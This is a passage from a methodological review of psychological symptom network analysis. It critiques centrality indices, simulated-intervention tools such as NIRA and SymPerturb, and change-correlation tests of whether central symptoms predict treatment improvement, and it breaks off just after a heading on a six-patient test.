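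Networks estimated for one person at a time seem to have the same problem. Cusack, Sandoval-Araujo and colleagues, in *What's Strength Centrality Got to Do With It*, found that a person's most central symptom changes over time, whether the set of symptoms stays the same or is selected at random. If such networks were used to personalise treatment, the target could change before the treatment had time to work.

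*Statistical Evidence in Psychological Networks* (2026), the largest check on published networks so far, reanalysed 293 networks from 126 papers. For each possible edge, it computed a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data if the edge exists divided by their probability if it doesn't. Fewer than 20% of the edges had a Bayes factor above 10 or below 1/10. About half had weak evidence for or against them, and a third had inconclusive evidence, with a Bayes factor between 1/3 and 3.

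Larger samples make it easier to tell which edges exist. The preprint of *Statistical Evidence in Psychological Networks* reports that when a network had more than 70 observations per possible edge, the data were sufficient to determine whether more than half of the possible edges were present or absent. A network of 20 symptoms has 190 possible edges, so it would need more than 13,300 people to reach that level. The study of insomnia, anxiety and depression in early pregnancy had about eight observations per possible edge, and many clinical studies are smaller.

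A node's strength can be well established even if few of its individual edges are certain, because strength adds up many edges and some of the errors cancel. But these figures do undermine the usual account of a central symptom, which names the particular neighbours that treatment is supposed to reach.

### The dispute over replication

Researchers have argued about whether symptom networks replicate since Forbes, Wright and colleagues published *Evidence that Psychopathology Symptom Networks Have Limited Replicability* in 2017. Borsboom and colleagues answered with a reanalysis titled *False Alarm?*. In 2019, Forbes and colleagues used new data to estimate networks of 16 depression and anxiety symptoms in 403 people, twice, one week apart. Of the 78 edges in the first network, 55 (70.5%) reappeared in the second with the same sign, and four switched sign. They also compared networks of post-traumatic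 stress symptoms across four datasets, and concluded that the standard methods were poorly suited to studying links between individual symptoms.

Fried, van Borkulo and Epskamp (2020), in *On the importance of estimating parameter uncertainty in network psychometrics*, attributed part of this to the estimation method. Most people in the sample had few symptoms, so their answers bunched at the low end of the scale, and polychoric correlations can be badly biased in such data. When Fried and colleagues used Spearman correlations, which rely only on the rank order of the answers, 65 of 80 edges (81.3%) reappeared and none switched sign. Of the missing edges, 70% were missing again, up from 54.8%.

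Fried and colleagues also objected to treating every difference between two estimates as a failure to replicate. A formal test had found no significant difference between the two networks, and Forbes and colleagues took this as a sign that the test was too lenient. Fried and colleagues compared that reasoning to rejecting a t-test because two group averages are not exactly equal. But they conceded that nobody knows how much power the test has when the data are skewed answers from the same people at two times. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that the networks are the same.

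The 81% replication rate is hard to judge because, according to Fried and colleagues, nobody has worked out how many edges should reappear under these conditions. Each network contained about 80 of the 120 possible edges, so about 65% of the first network's edges would have reappeared even if the second network's edges had been placed at random. Both networks also used data from the same people, which should make them more similar than networks from two separate groups. The networks clearly have some structure that persists, but the replication rate overstates how stable it is.

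The two sides hardly disagree about centrality. Both report a CS of 0.13 for these networks, about half the minimum. Forbes and colleagues take this as evidence that the networks are unreliable. Fried and colleagues reply that the software gave a clear warning and that nobody should interpret the order of the nodes. A sample of 403 people was too small to establish which of the 16 symptoms was most central.

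Collecting more data would solve this problem but not the problem of common causes. If a single condition caused all the symptoms, then as the sample grew, the ranking of symptoms by estimated strength would match their ranking by loading more and more closely. CS would approach its maximum and different research groups would find the same central symptom, but treating that symptom would still not improve the others.

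### Do factor loadings have the same problem?

Network theorists have a good reply to the argument from factor loadings. Factor models and network models can describe the same correlations, so a network of causes can produce what looks like a high loading, just as a common factor can produce what looks like a central node. Van Bork and colleagues give the example of a lake, where water quality and biodiversity rise and fall together because each supports the other. No one needs to propose a hidden variable called "lake health" to explain this. Depressive symptoms may be correlated for a similar reason, so a psychologist who insists on a common factor is assuming a cause that the data do not establish.

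The correlations among the three symptoms with loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 also fit two systems with no common factor. In one, A causes B and C, and B causes C, while in the other all these effects run in the opposite direction. Both systems produce the same network as the common factor, with A as the most central node.

| What produces the correlations | Total effect of changing A | Total effect of changing B | Total effect of changing C |
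|---|---|---|---|
| A common factor causes A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A causes B and C, and B causes C | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0 |
| C causes B and A, and B causes A | 0 | 0.43 | 0.56 |

So the reply is correct that the resemblance between strength and loadings does not prove that a common factor exists, and the centrality ranking does pick the right target in the second system. But the reply is no reason to expect the second system rather than the other two. It is a defense of the network theory of mental disorders, which may well be true of many patients, but it adds no support for the centrality hypothesis.

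In Hallquist and colleagues' simulations, strength and factor loadings were almost interchangeable, even though the items had no influence on one another. This makes it hard to accept Chambon and colleagues' claim that strength assesses influence directly, while a loading measures how well an item reflects an underlying construct. They use this claim to argue that researchers who want to know which variables have the most influence should prefer strength to loadings. But they also warn that centrality does not support causal conclusions, and it is unclear what "influence" means if it isn't causal.

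Researchers can sometimes rule out a simple model. A single common factor, for example, cannot produce the collider pattern described earlier, in which A and C are uncorrelated but both correlate with B. But a factor model with more factors, or a network model with more edges, can fit almost any data. In *Lack of Theory Building and Testing Impedes Progress*, Fried criticises researchers for overlooking this when they infer from a well-fitting factor model that a psychological construct exists, or from a network model what clinicians should treat. His simulation shows that even an excellent fit to plentiful, high-quality data does little to support the theory behind a model.

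Van Bork and colleagues say that anyone who uses a factor model should be ready to defend the assumption that the data behave as if they had a common cause. By the same standard, anyone who recommends treating the central symptom should be ready to defend the assumption that its edges are causal effects. The correlations cannot establish this, but changing A and measuring B and C would test it, because the combined change in B and C would be 0, 0.80 and 0 in the three systems in the table.

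## Simulated treatments on estimated networks

It is hard to change one symptom in a patient without changing others, so many researchers have simulated treatments on the estimated network instead. Some delete symptoms and check how well connected the rest remain. Others shift one symptom in the fitted model and compute how the rest change.

### Deleting symptoms

Castro, Ferreira and colleagues (2019), in *The Differential Role of Central and Bridge Symptoms in Deactivating Psychopathological Networks*, took 51 networks from 36 earlier studies. They deleted symptoms one at a time, in order of degree, strength or one of two measures of bridging, and compared the results with those from 2,000 random orders. After each deletion they recorded the number of remaining edges, the average shortest path length, and the number of components (separate pieces of the network).

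Deleting central symptoms had a larger effect than random deletion on only one of the three measures. Deletion by degree added 2.3 components at its peak and deletion by strength added 1.8, compared with 0.9 for random deletion. But random deletion lengthened the paths more and halved the number of edges sooner, after 19% of the symptoms had been deleted, compared with 24% for degree and 28% for strength. Castro and colleagues suggest that the top symptoms may be connected mostly to each other, so that deleting the first few leaves the next ones with few edges to lose.

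The 19% figure is odd, though. An edge remains only if both of its symptoms do, so deleting a fifth of the symptoms at random should leave about 64% of the edges on average, in any network. Halving the number of edges should require deleting about 29% of the symptoms. I would therefore put little weight on the finding that random deletion was quicker.

In a second study, *Centrality measures in psychological networks*, Castro, Gysi and colleagues (2024) analysed the individual networks of 40 people with depression or generalised anxiety who had rated their symptoms four times a day for 30 days. They deleted symptoms from each network in order of centrality, either fixing the order at the start or recalculating centrality after every deletion. Once half of the symptoms were gone, they measured the network's density, which is the share of possible edges that exist.

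| Order of deletion | Components added, fixed order | Components added, recalculated | Density, fixed order | Density, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 2.30 | 4.20 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Eigenvector centrality | 0.88 | 3.50 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Strength | 1.02 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Random | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Choosing symptoms by degree worked best throughout. Choosing by strength worked no better than chance, and with recalculation it split the networks less than random deletion did. The study suggests that clinicians might speed up recovery by remeasuring symptoms before each intervention and treating the one with the highest degree.

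Zhang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Comparisons of Targeted Treatment for Mental Disorders Based on Network Analysis*, reached a more confident conclusion. They estimated a network of 90 questionnaire items from 1,121 adolescents with high symptom scores, then deleted items by expected influence or in 6,000 random orders. Their outcome was natural connectivity:

$$\bar\lambda=\ln\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{\lambda_i}\Big)$$

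The λ<sub>i</sub> are the eigenvalues of the table of edge weights, and N is the number of nodes. The measure rises with the number and weight of routes through the network that start and end at the same node. It fell faster when the researchers deleted central items first, and fastest when they recalculated expected influence after each deletion. Zhang and colleagues infer that treating central symptoms works better than untargeted treatment, and that feelings of worthlessness should be treated first. The worthlessness item had an expected influence of 1.20, and the next two items each had 1.19.

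### Why connectivity falls

These results are in large part arithmetic. Deleting a symptom lowers a network's total absolute edge weight by that symptom's strength. In the earlier invented network of five items, the total is 1.45. Deleting low mood removes 0.75 and leaves 0.70, while deleting a random item removes 0.58 on average. We can work out which deletion removes more without a simulation, and the answer would be the same if the edges had nothing to do with causes.

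Similarly, deleting the symptom with the highest degree removes the most edges, which helps to explain the table above. Density and degree both count edges, so deleting by degree lowers density, whereas strength depends on weights, which density ignores. A fixed order guarantees the largest loss of edges only for the first deletion, because the next symptom may already have lost some of its edges. Recalculating the order after each deletion restores the guarantee.

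A sparser network also does not show that patients are healthier, because deleting a symptom gives no estimate of how severe the remaining symptoms would be. In a Gaussian network, holding a symptom at any fixed value leaves the edges among the others unchanged. The network without fatigue therefore describes patients who have all been cured of fatigue just as well as patients who are all as exhausted as possible.

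Castro and colleagues are fairly open about this in both studies. In the 2024 study, they say that evidence linking network properties to psychological states is inconsistent, and in the 2019 study, they mention samples in which connectivity rose between admission and discharge. Zhang and colleagues, however, treat lower connectivity as improvement, and their inference about treatment depends on it.

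### Shifting a symptom's threshold

The second family of methods at least has an outcome that matters to patients, namely how many symptoms they have. Early versions forced a symptom to zero, which few real treatments achieve. Lunansky and colleagues (2022), in *Intervening on psychopathology networks*, replaced this with a partial change in the NodeIdentifyR algorithm (NIRA). It works on yes/no symptoms and the Ising model, in which each symptom has a threshold τ for how readily it occurs by itself. A typical analysis runs as follows:

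1. Fit the Ising model to the patients' answers.
2. Compute the standard deviation of the estimated thresholds across symptoms.
3. Lower one symptom's threshold by two of these standard deviations to imitate treatment, or raise it by two to imitate a worsening.
4. Simulate 5,000 people from the altered model and average their number of symptoms.
5. Compare this average with that of 5,000 people simulated from the original model.
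6. Repeat for every symptom and rank them by the size of the change.

*Potential symptom management targets following transarterial chemoembolization*, a study of liver cancer patients, used this procedure on 14 symptoms. The study notes that the total score includes the symptom whose threshold was shifted. This can distort the ranking. Suppose half of the patients have a symptom with no edges, and two standard deviations of the thresholds equal 2. Lowering the symptom's threshold by that amount cuts its frequency from 50% to 12%, so the average number of symptoms drops by 0.38 even though no other symptom changes. A rare symptom with many edges could easily rank lower.

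The simple remedy is to leave the shifted item out of the total, as *The co-occurrence of victimization, perpetration, and bystander responses in adolescent school bullying* did. Five of its 26 items, when shifted, detectably reduced the total of the other 25. All five concerned how bystanders respond.

A more basic limitation concerns direction. For a small shift in the threshold of symptom i, the Ising model gives the response of symptom j exactly:

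$$\frac{\partial E[x_j]}{\partial \tau_i}=\mathrm{Cov}(x_i,x_j)$$

For a small shift, the predicted response is proportional to the covariance between the two symptoms, which is the same in both directions. Easing insomnia slightly is therefore predicted to reduce fatigue by as much as the same shift in fatigue would reduce insomnia. So for small shifts, NIRA ranks symptoms by the sum of their covariances with all symptoms, including their own variance. The response to larger shifts is not linear, but the model still uses a single weight for both directions of each edge.

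This conflicts with what some users expect from the method. Wu and Wang (2025), in *Simulated Intervention on Cross-Sectional Nested Data*, draw two networks with identical centrality. Symptom A affects the other four symptoms in the first network and is affected by them in the second. They claim that NIRA overcomes this ambiguity by simulating causal processes, but its only input is the fitted undirected model, so it gives the same answer in both cases if that model is the same.

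*Simulation Intervention for Cross-Sectional Network Models*, a tutorial, repeats the claim about direction but also criticises researchers who use NIRA for usually skipping three checks: whether the edges stay the same when a symptom's level changes, whether the simulated effects are statistically significant, and whether repeated simulations agree. All three are worth doing, but none of them tests whether an edge is causal.

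NIRA would correctly predict the effects of a real treatment if symptoms influenced each other equally in both directions, as in the balanced loops described earlier, and if the treatment changed only one symptom's threshold.

### The Gaussian version

NIRA needs yes/no answers, while most questionnaires use graded ones. *GGMNIRA as a Gaussian Graphical Model Extension of the NodeIdentifyR Algorithm* adapts the idea to partial correlation networks. The method adds a constant δ to a node's conditional mean, the value the model expects for that node given all the others. The change then spreads to the neighbours and partly returns. With Σ as the covariance matrix of the standardised items and Θ as its inverse, the new means are

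$$\mu' = \delta\,\Theta_{ii}\,\Sigma_{\cdot i}$$

where Σ<sub>·i</sub> is the column of Σ for node i. The importance of the node is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the old one, a measure of how far apart they are. All variances and covariances stay the same, so the divergence reduces to

$$D_{KL}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^2\,\Theta_{ii}^2=\frac{\delta^2}{2(1-R_i^2)^2}$$

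R<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup> is the node's predictability, the share of its variance that the other nodes explain. The second form of the equation shows that the simulated treatment ranks nodes in the same order as predictability. The paper acknowledges this but argues that the two measures differ in meaning and that the simulation covers cases that predictability does not, such as shifting a whole group of symptoms at once.

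I think the equivalence is more damaging than that. A symptom is easy to predict if it has many causes in the network, whether or not it affects other symptoms. In the earlier collider example, where A and C each cause B, setting δ to 1 gives B a divergence of 2.00 and A and C 1.13 each. The method therefore picks B, the only symptom whose treatment would help no other. The divergence also squares δ, so it is the same whether the change is for the better or for the worse.

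In simulated networks of eight nodes, the method found the true top node in 17% to 29% of samples of 100 people, compared with 12.5% for guessing. With 1,000 people, it did so in at least 95% of samples. These networks were selected to have a clear top node, so the top node may be harder to find in real networks. The "true" top node was the one with the largest divergence in the generating model, which is not necessarily the one with the largest causal effect.

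The paper's own example shows how much the choice of model matters. It analyses eight items about being unable to rest without feeling bad, answered by 745 people. The Gaussian version ranked "feeling like a loser during rest" first, with a divergence of 7.89, and an item on cognitive bias last, with 2.05. When the researchers recoded the same answers as yes/no, counting only the highest of the five options as yes, and ran the original NIRA, the cognitive bias item came first. They attribute the change to the recoding, which is plausible because it discards most of the information. Still, a clinician with only yes/no data would have been advised to target the item that the Gaussian version ranked last.

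### SymPerturb

Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SymPerturb converts symptom-network structure into testable intervention priorities*, offer a more elaborate tool and are more careful about what it can establish. Its basic operation, virtual knockout, sets a symptom to a chosen level, here zero. If symptom j has mean μ<sub>j</sub> and variance σ<sub>jj</sub>, the average levels of the other symptoms change by

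$$-\,\Sigma_{-j,j}\,\sigma_{jj}^{-1}\,\mu_j$$

The first term holds the covariances of the other symptoms with j. Dividing them by the variance of j gives the slopes from regressing each of the others on j alone. The formula then multiplies each slope by how far j has to fall. For example, if fatigue has a mean of 2.4 and a variance of 0.64, and its covariance with low mood is 0.32, the slope is 0.5 and removing fatigue lowers low mood by 1.2 points. Severe symptoms have further to fall, so they tend to rank higher than they would based on their edges alone.

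SymPerturb can also reduce a symptom partially, weaken edges or treat two symptoms together. Its priority score, which runs from 0 to 100, currently combines seven outcomes, including the average improvement in the other symptoms and the share of them that improve noticeably. Three of the seven (total effect, effect per dose and response to a small dose) are algebraically equivalent when the model is linear and the scale has no upper or lower limit, so an equally weighted score then counts the same thing three times.

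Zhu and colleagues tested the score on an invented network of 22 symptoms, drawing 200 datasets at each sample size. The median rank correlation between the estimated and true scores was 0.70 with 250 people, 0.82 with 500 and 0.88 with 1,000. With 250 people, 95% of the correlations fell between 0.39 and 0.88. The score's rank correlation with strength was 0.52, so choosing targets by one measure or the other would often lead to different symptoms, but this correlation alone doesn't show which measure is the better guide.

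These figures are provisional. They come from an earlier version of the score with an eighth component, robustness, which the datasets recovered very poorly (correlations of 0.07 to 0.13). Zhu and colleagues have since dropped it and say that all results for the composite score must be regenerated. The new figures may well be better, but good recovery will still mean only that a sample was large enough to estimate the "true" score, which SymPerturb computes from the exact parameters of an undirected generating network. Zhu and colleagues call this internal verification and distinguish it from causal validation.

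### Adding time

A follow-up by the same team, *tSymPerturb converts longitudinal symptom networks into time-indexed intervention strategies* (2026), uses data from two occasions to predict each symptom at the second from all symptoms at the first, so the edges have a direction. In its invented system, the score's rank correlation with the strength of outgoing edges was 0.80. Fatigue had the largest effect after one step and rumination after four, so the best target depended on the time horizon. The time order rules out some of the errors described above, but an unmeasured cause can still make one symptom predict another. The paper presents its results only as predictions.

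Network control theory, which psychologists have borrowed from engineering, also starts from a model of change over time. Let A be the matrix of effects from one measurement to the next. A node's average controllability is the sum of all squared responses to a single push on that node:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\lVert A^k e_i\rVert^2$$

Here e<sub>i</sub> is a push of one unit on node i, and A<sup>k</sup>e<sub>i</sub> is what remains of that push across the network after k steps. A second statistic, modal controllability, is high for nodes that can move the network into states that are otherwise hard to reach. Unlike centrality, these simulations can include the cost of an intervention and give priority to particular symptoms. But they need a matrix of real effects. If a researcher enters undirected partial correlations instead, the most connected node again tends to score highest. For example,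 in the line A–B–C with edges of 0.45, average controllability is 1.67 for B and 1.33 for A and C.

### One prediction for several causal structures

In the fitted model of the same three variables, with correlations of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, using SymPerturb's formula to lower B by one standard deviation lowers A and C by 0.5 each, a total of 1.0. The formula uses only the correlations, so it gives this total whatever the causal structure. The total is correct if B causes both A and C. If A causes B and B causes C, or the chain runs the other way, the real total is 0.5.

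The model predicts a total of 0.75 for A and the same for C. Each prediction is right only if the chain starts at that symptom, and otherwise the real total is 0. In each of the three structures, the model's prediction is right only for the symptom that no other symptom causes. A researcher who knew which symptom that was would already have much of the causal knowledge that the simulation was supposed to supply.

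With a common factor, even that exception no longer holds. For the earlier symptoms with loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the formula predicts totals of 0.80, 0.72 and 0.56, but the real totals are all 0.

### What simulation can still do

Simulated treatments are still more useful than centrality in one respect, because they yield predictions an experiment can refute. An experiment can test the prediction that lowering B by one standard deviation will lower A and C by half a standard deviation each, whereas a strength of 0.89 for B doesn't imply any particular result. *A Latent profile and network intervention analysis of psychosomatic symptoms*, which ran NIRA on data from lung cancer patients, accordingly describes its results as hypothesis-generating and calls for longitudinal or experimental studies to validate them. Zhu and colleagues want researchers to check first whether changes in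 the target precede the predicted changes elsewhere, and then to run experiments that measure whether the treatment changed the target.

Simulation can also help researchers choose an experiment. They can write down several causal structures that might be true, rather than trusting one fitted model, and compute what each implies. For A, B and C, changing only A would affect the others if the chain starts at A, but not if the chain runs the other way or if B causes both A and C. Changing only B would distinguish all three structures. Only C would respond if the chain runs from A to C, only A would respond if it runs from C to A, and both would respond if B causes both.

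## Whether central symptoms predict improvement in patients

Clinics routinely record patients' symptoms before and after treatment, so researchers can compare centrality with real improvement without running a new experiment. If a central symptom drives the others, then patients whose central symptom eases a lot should also see their other symptoms ease a lot. Robinaugh, Millner and McNally (2016), in *Identifying Highly Influential Nodes in the Complicated Grief Network*, turned this idea into a test that most later studies copied:

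1. Estimate a network from the first assessment and compute each symptom's centrality.
2. For each patient, subtract the first score from the second on every symptom.
3. For each symptom, correlate its change with the summed change in all the other symptoms, across patients. The result is the symptom's change correlation.
4. Across symptoms, correlate centrality with the change correlation.

Writing Δx<sub>i</sub> for the change in symptom i, the change correlation is

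$$r_i=\mathrm{cor}\Big(\Delta x_i,\ \sum_{j\neq i}\Delta x_j\Big)$$

The last step has one data point per symptom, however many patients took part. Spiller and colleagues calculate that a questionnaire needs at least 21 symptoms for an 80% chance of detecting a strong relationship, and 64 for a medium one. Most symptom questionnaires are shorter than that, so the results below have wide margins of error.

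### Grief, social anxiety and anorexia

Robinaugh and colleagues first simulated networks in which each edge was a causal influence, equally strong in both directions. When all the edges were positive, a node's expected influence correlated 0.96 on average with the effect of switching it off. They then studied 195 bereaved people who had rated 13 symptoms of complicated grief 6 and 18 months after a death. The study did not provide any treatment.

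The change correlations ran from 0.05 for avoidance to 0.44 for the feeling that life is empty. Strength correlated 0.66 with them (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.89). But the strength values were unreliable. When Robinaugh and colleagues split the sample in half at random and estimated a network in each half, the two sets of values correlated only 0.42 on average. Their supplementary tables don't give each symptom's severity or how many people reported it, so neither can be checked as a baseline. The tables do give the spread of each symptom's change, which correlates only about 0.20 with the change correlations, so strength did better than this crude baseline.

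Rodebaugh, Tonge and colleagues (2018), in *Does Centrality in a Cross-Sectional Network Suggest Intervention Targets*, came closer to how a clinician would use a published network. They estimated a network from 910 people with social anxiety disorder and tested it on 244 others in three treatment studies, 155 of whom provided data after treatment. The questionnaire asked about fear and avoidance in 24 situations, such as parties and phone calls. The 48 answers overlapped too much for the network model to handle properly, so the researchers added the fear and avoidance scores for each situation and merged two pairs of similar situations, which left 22 nodes.

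Strength correlated 0.48 with the change correlations, and betweenness 0.53. Infrequency, the number of people who scored zero on an item, is a much simpler measure but had a stronger correlation (−0.61), meaning that changes in rarer problems were less correlated with changes in other items. An item's standard deviation had almost no correlation (0.04). In a regression that included both centrality and infrequency, each predicted the change correlations independently of the other.

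Rodebaugh and colleagues also tested whether changes in central items were associated with changes on three other questionnaires, which measured anxiety in social interactions, fear of negative evaluation, and disability. Betweenness was not significantly correlated with how closely an item's changes tracked changes on each questionnaire (0.18, 0.19 and 0.38), and strength centrality did no better. The corresponding correlations for infrequency were −0.68, −0.73 and −0.78.

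This is hard to explain if central symptoms cause the others. If fear of talking to strangers drives social anxiety, it should also affect answers to a second questionnaire about social interaction, not only the other answers on the same form. Rodebaugh and colleagues suggest that the most central items may have been those most affected by features specific to the form, such as its instruction to think about the past week. They also mention a more favorable explanation, that the network should have included the other questionnaires from the start.

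The positive result was also somewhat fragile. It held when the researchers reduced every item to high or low before estimating the network. But when they estimated the network from the treated patients, no item property clearly predicted change within the questionnaire. That sample, however, was too small to give stable centrality values.

In *Central Symptoms Predict Posttreatment Outcomes and Clinical Impairment in Anorexia Nervosa*, Elliott and colleagues (2020) followed 142 adults with anorexia for two years and tested whether the symptoms that were more central at the start better predicted how patients fared later. Feeling fat and fear of weight gain were among the most central symptoms. Centrality accounted for 52% and 55% of the differences in predictive value between symptoms (correlations of about 0.72 and 0.74).

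These are the most impressive figures in this literature, but they concern prognosis, and a symptom that predicts the outcome well may not be a good target for treatment. A symptom that closely tracks the overall severity of the illness will predict the outcome even if it causes nothing. The study's abstract does not compare centrality with any simpler property of the symptoms. In another prognosis study that Spiller and colleagues describe, centrality was not significantly more closely related to the outcome than a plain count of symptoms.

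### Post-traumatic stress

Two studies applied the change-correlation test to post-traumatic stress. Papini and colleagues (2020) used a 17-item questionnaire with 306 women who also had a substance use disorder. Strength and predictability both correlated with the change correlations. It is unclear whether average severity did too, because Spiller and colleagues write in one passage that it did and in another that it did not. Papini and colleagues did not examine infrequency.

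Spiller and colleagues then ran the largest of these tests, with 710 male veterans who completed treatment at an Israeli military clinic. The treatments included cognitive behavioural therapy, psychodynamic therapy, group therapy and medication. Clinicians and patients each rated the same 17 symptoms before and after treatment, so the researchers could run the test on both sets of ratings. They also repeated it without amnesia (difficulty remembering parts of the trauma), because earlier research had found that this symptom behaves unlike the rest. The table shows how each property, measured before treatment, correlated with the change correlations.

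| Property of the symptom | Clinician ratings, all 17 | Clinician ratings, no amnesia | Self-ratings, all 17 | Self-ratings, no amnesia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 0.24 | −0.09 | 0.04 | −0.10 |
| Expected influence | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Predictability | 0.44 | −0.05 | 0.45 | −0.04 |
| Average severity | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Infrequency | −0.86 | −0.69 | −0.84 | −0.61 |

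Strength, the centrality index that most treatment advice relies on, did not predict improvement. Expected influence appeared to predict it, but only because of one of the 17 symptoms. The correlation-stability coefficient was above 0.7 in both networks, so unstable centrality estimates can't explain the failure. Average symptom severity and infrequency predicted improvement in all four analyses.

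Severity predicts so well because a symptom that most patients don't have at the start cannot improve, so its change scores contain little besides noise and correlate weakly with everything. Treating the symptoms most patients complain of is also roughly what therapists already do. Rodebaugh and colleagues point out that common symptoms might still be important causes, but these data can't show whether they are.

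Other researchers have followed networks over time without making this comparison. In *Structure and stability of symptoms in first episode psychosis*, Griffiths, Leighton and colleagues (2021) found that depression had the highest strength in 1,027 patients, both at the start and a year later. They suggest that treating depressive symptoms might bring "global symptom improvements". But a symptom can be central at both times even if its improvement isn't associated with improvement in other symptoms. *Network changes in psychopathological symptoms following cognitive behavioral therapy*, a study of social anxiety in 29 clinics, found that worthlessness and feeling inferior had very high expected influence before treatment, both in patients who later recovered and in those who didn't.

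### A common cause would pass the test

Even if the two rankings had agreed perfectly in every study, a common factor would explain the agreement as well as causal symptoms would. In the earlier example, one condition underlies three symptoms with loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the symptoms' strengths follow the same order.

If a drug acts on the condition, more in some patients than in others, each symptom changes in proportion to its loading, plus some change of its own. If the condition and the symptom-specific parts are equally stable over time, the changes correlate exactly as the symptoms did. The change correlations are 0.51 for A, 0.44 for B and 0.33 for C. Across the three symptoms, centrality correlates above 0.99 with the change correlation, even though no symptom affects another.

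The test does not even need a treatment to succeed. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the symptoms, and suppose each patient's second set of answers, x<sub>2</sub>, is a fresh draw from the same distribution as the first, x<sub>1</sub>. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_2-x_1)=\Sigma+\Sigma=2\Sigma$$

The differences have the same correlations as the original answers. Steps 1 and 3 of the test therefore summarize the same correlation matrix, and it would be surprising if their results were unrelated. Epskamp raised a related objection when he reviewed Rodebaugh and colleagues' paper. He noted that centrality might predict change merely because extreme scores tend to move back towards the average. Rodebaugh and colleagues call this point essential and say they could not address it adequately. A randomly assigned control group would help, because its scores would move back towards the average in the same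 way.

A symptom can also rank high on both centrality and change correlation without affecting any other symptom. In the collider example, A and C each cause B, and B affects neither. If the changes follow the same pattern, B's change correlation is 0.71, against 0.29 for A and C. B is also the most central, so both measures rank it first, although it is the only one of the three whose treatment would not improve another symptom.

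### What a failure refutes

By the same reasoning, Spiller and colleagues' negative result does not show that central symptoms lack influence. In the chain where A causes B and B causes C, A is the best target, with a total effect of 0.75. But A's change correlation is only 0.43, the same as C's, while B's is 0.63. An index that correctly ranked A first would have done poorly on this test.

A study could also miss a real effect for more ordinary reasons. If a treatment barely changes the central symptom in anyone, or changes it by the same amount in everyone, the correlations will show little of that symptom's influence. In Spiller and colleagues' data, the structure of each network differed significantly before and after treatment, so the edges from the first assessment may not describe what happened during therapy. And with only 16 symptoms, the confidence interval for expected influence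 in the clinicians' ratings ran from −0.29 to 0.66, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible.

The failure weakens the practical case for centrality. To predict which symptom's improvement will accompany improvement elsewhere, a clinician can use each symptom's average score before treatment, which predicted this better than centrality in the largest sample and more consistently across questionnaires. The failure also removes some of the support advocates might have drawn from the grief study, because a real causal pattern should not depend on whether the questionnaire includes one odd symptom.

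### Following one person over time

Two assessments months apart reveal little about the order in which symptoms change. Many researchers therefore ask people to rate their symptoms several times a day and estimate a time-ordered network. The usual model, a first-order vector autoregression, predicts all of a person's symptoms from the same symptoms at the previous measurement:

$$y_t=c+\Phi\,y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$$

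Here y<sub>t</sub> lists the symptom levels at time t, c holds constants and ε<sub>t</sub> holds random shocks. The entry of Φ in row j and column i is how much a higher current level of symptom i raises the prediction for symptom j at the next measurement, with the current levels of the other symptoms, including j, held fixed. This entry becomes the weight of an arrow from i to j. The sum of the weights on the arrows leaving a node is its outgoing expected influence, which no longer mixes what a symptom predicts with what predicts it.

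The apparent treatment target can change with the type of network, even when the ratings are the same. In *Dynamic networks of prolonged grief symptoms in daily life*, 229 bereaved adults rated 11 symptoms five times a day for two weeks. Yearning and sadness had the strongest connections in the network based on differences between people. In the time-ordered network, emotional numbness had the greatest positive influence on the other symptoms at the next measurement.

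In a 2017 study of depression by Bos and colleagues, which Rodebaugh and colleagues summarise, a symptom's strength centrality in a network of many people measured once also did not predict its strength centrality in the networks of individuals over time. The sample of 104 people was small for this purpose.

Unmeasured causes can still produce false arrows, and the arrows also depend on the time between measurements. Ryan and Hamaker borrow the example of aspirin, which has a negligible effect on a headache after two minutes, a strong effect after two hours and none after a day.

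An invented example shows how the time between measurements can reverse a ranking. Suppose that raising A by one unit raises B by 0.5 half an hour later, that raising B by one unit raises C by 0.8 half an hour later, and that no symptom otherwise persists. With half-hourly measurements, B has the larger outgoing influence, 0.8 against A's 0.5. With hourly measurements, A ranks first. Its effect has passed through B and reached C, giving it an influence of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, while B's effect has ended, giving it an influence of 0. In matrix terms, the hourly Φ is the half-hourly Φ multiplied by itself.

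Researchers usually read such an arrow as a direct effect, but the arrow and the direct effect can have opposite signs. In Ryan and Hamaker's invented system of stress and discomfort, anxiety has a strong negative direct effect on physical discomfort from moment to moment. Yet the hourly arrow from anxiety to physical discomfort is weakly positive (0.08), because over an hour the indirect effects outweigh the direct one.

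### Centrality in continuous time

Ryan and Hamaker's remedy is to model how fast each symptom is changing at every instant:

$$\frac{dy(t)}{dt}=A\,y(t)+W(t)$$

The matrix A, called the drift matrix, holds the direct effects of each symptom's current level on the others' rates of change, and W(t) is random noise. Once researchers have estimated A, they can calculate the arrows for any interval Δt with the matrix exponential, which adds up all the direct and indirect routes:

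$$\Phi(\Delta t)=e^{A\Delta t}$$

The method can use unevenly spaced measurements, which suits phone surveys that arrive at random times. It also ties centrality to a defined intervention. For a pulse, which raises one symptom briefly, the total effect centrality of symptom i is the summed effect on all the other symptoms after a time Δt:

$$TEC_i(\Delta t)=\sum_{j\neq i}\big[e^{A\Delta t}\big]_{ji}$$

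This gives a curve over time, so the best symptom to target for relief within the hour may be a poor target for relief by evening. Ryan and Hamaker define indirect effect centrality for a press, which holds a symptom steady. It measures how much the press would weaken the other symptoms' effects on one another. The value can be negative, which means the press would strengthen those effects.

They applied both to data from one person who answered 1,476 short surveys over 239 days, at intervals from 13.5 minutes to 42 hours. Among self-doubt, fatigue, irritation and restlessness, restlessness had the highest total effect centrality at every interval up to five hours, and its centrality peaked at about 45 minutes. It also had the highest indirect effect centrality, so it looked like the best target for either kind of intervention. In the conventional model, restlessness was only narrowly ahead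 of irritation and self-doubt on expected influence, and it tied with irritation on betweenness.

The new measures are better because they specify the intervention and when to look for its effect. But nobody intervened on this person's restlessness to see whether their other feelings changed too.

### A test in six patients

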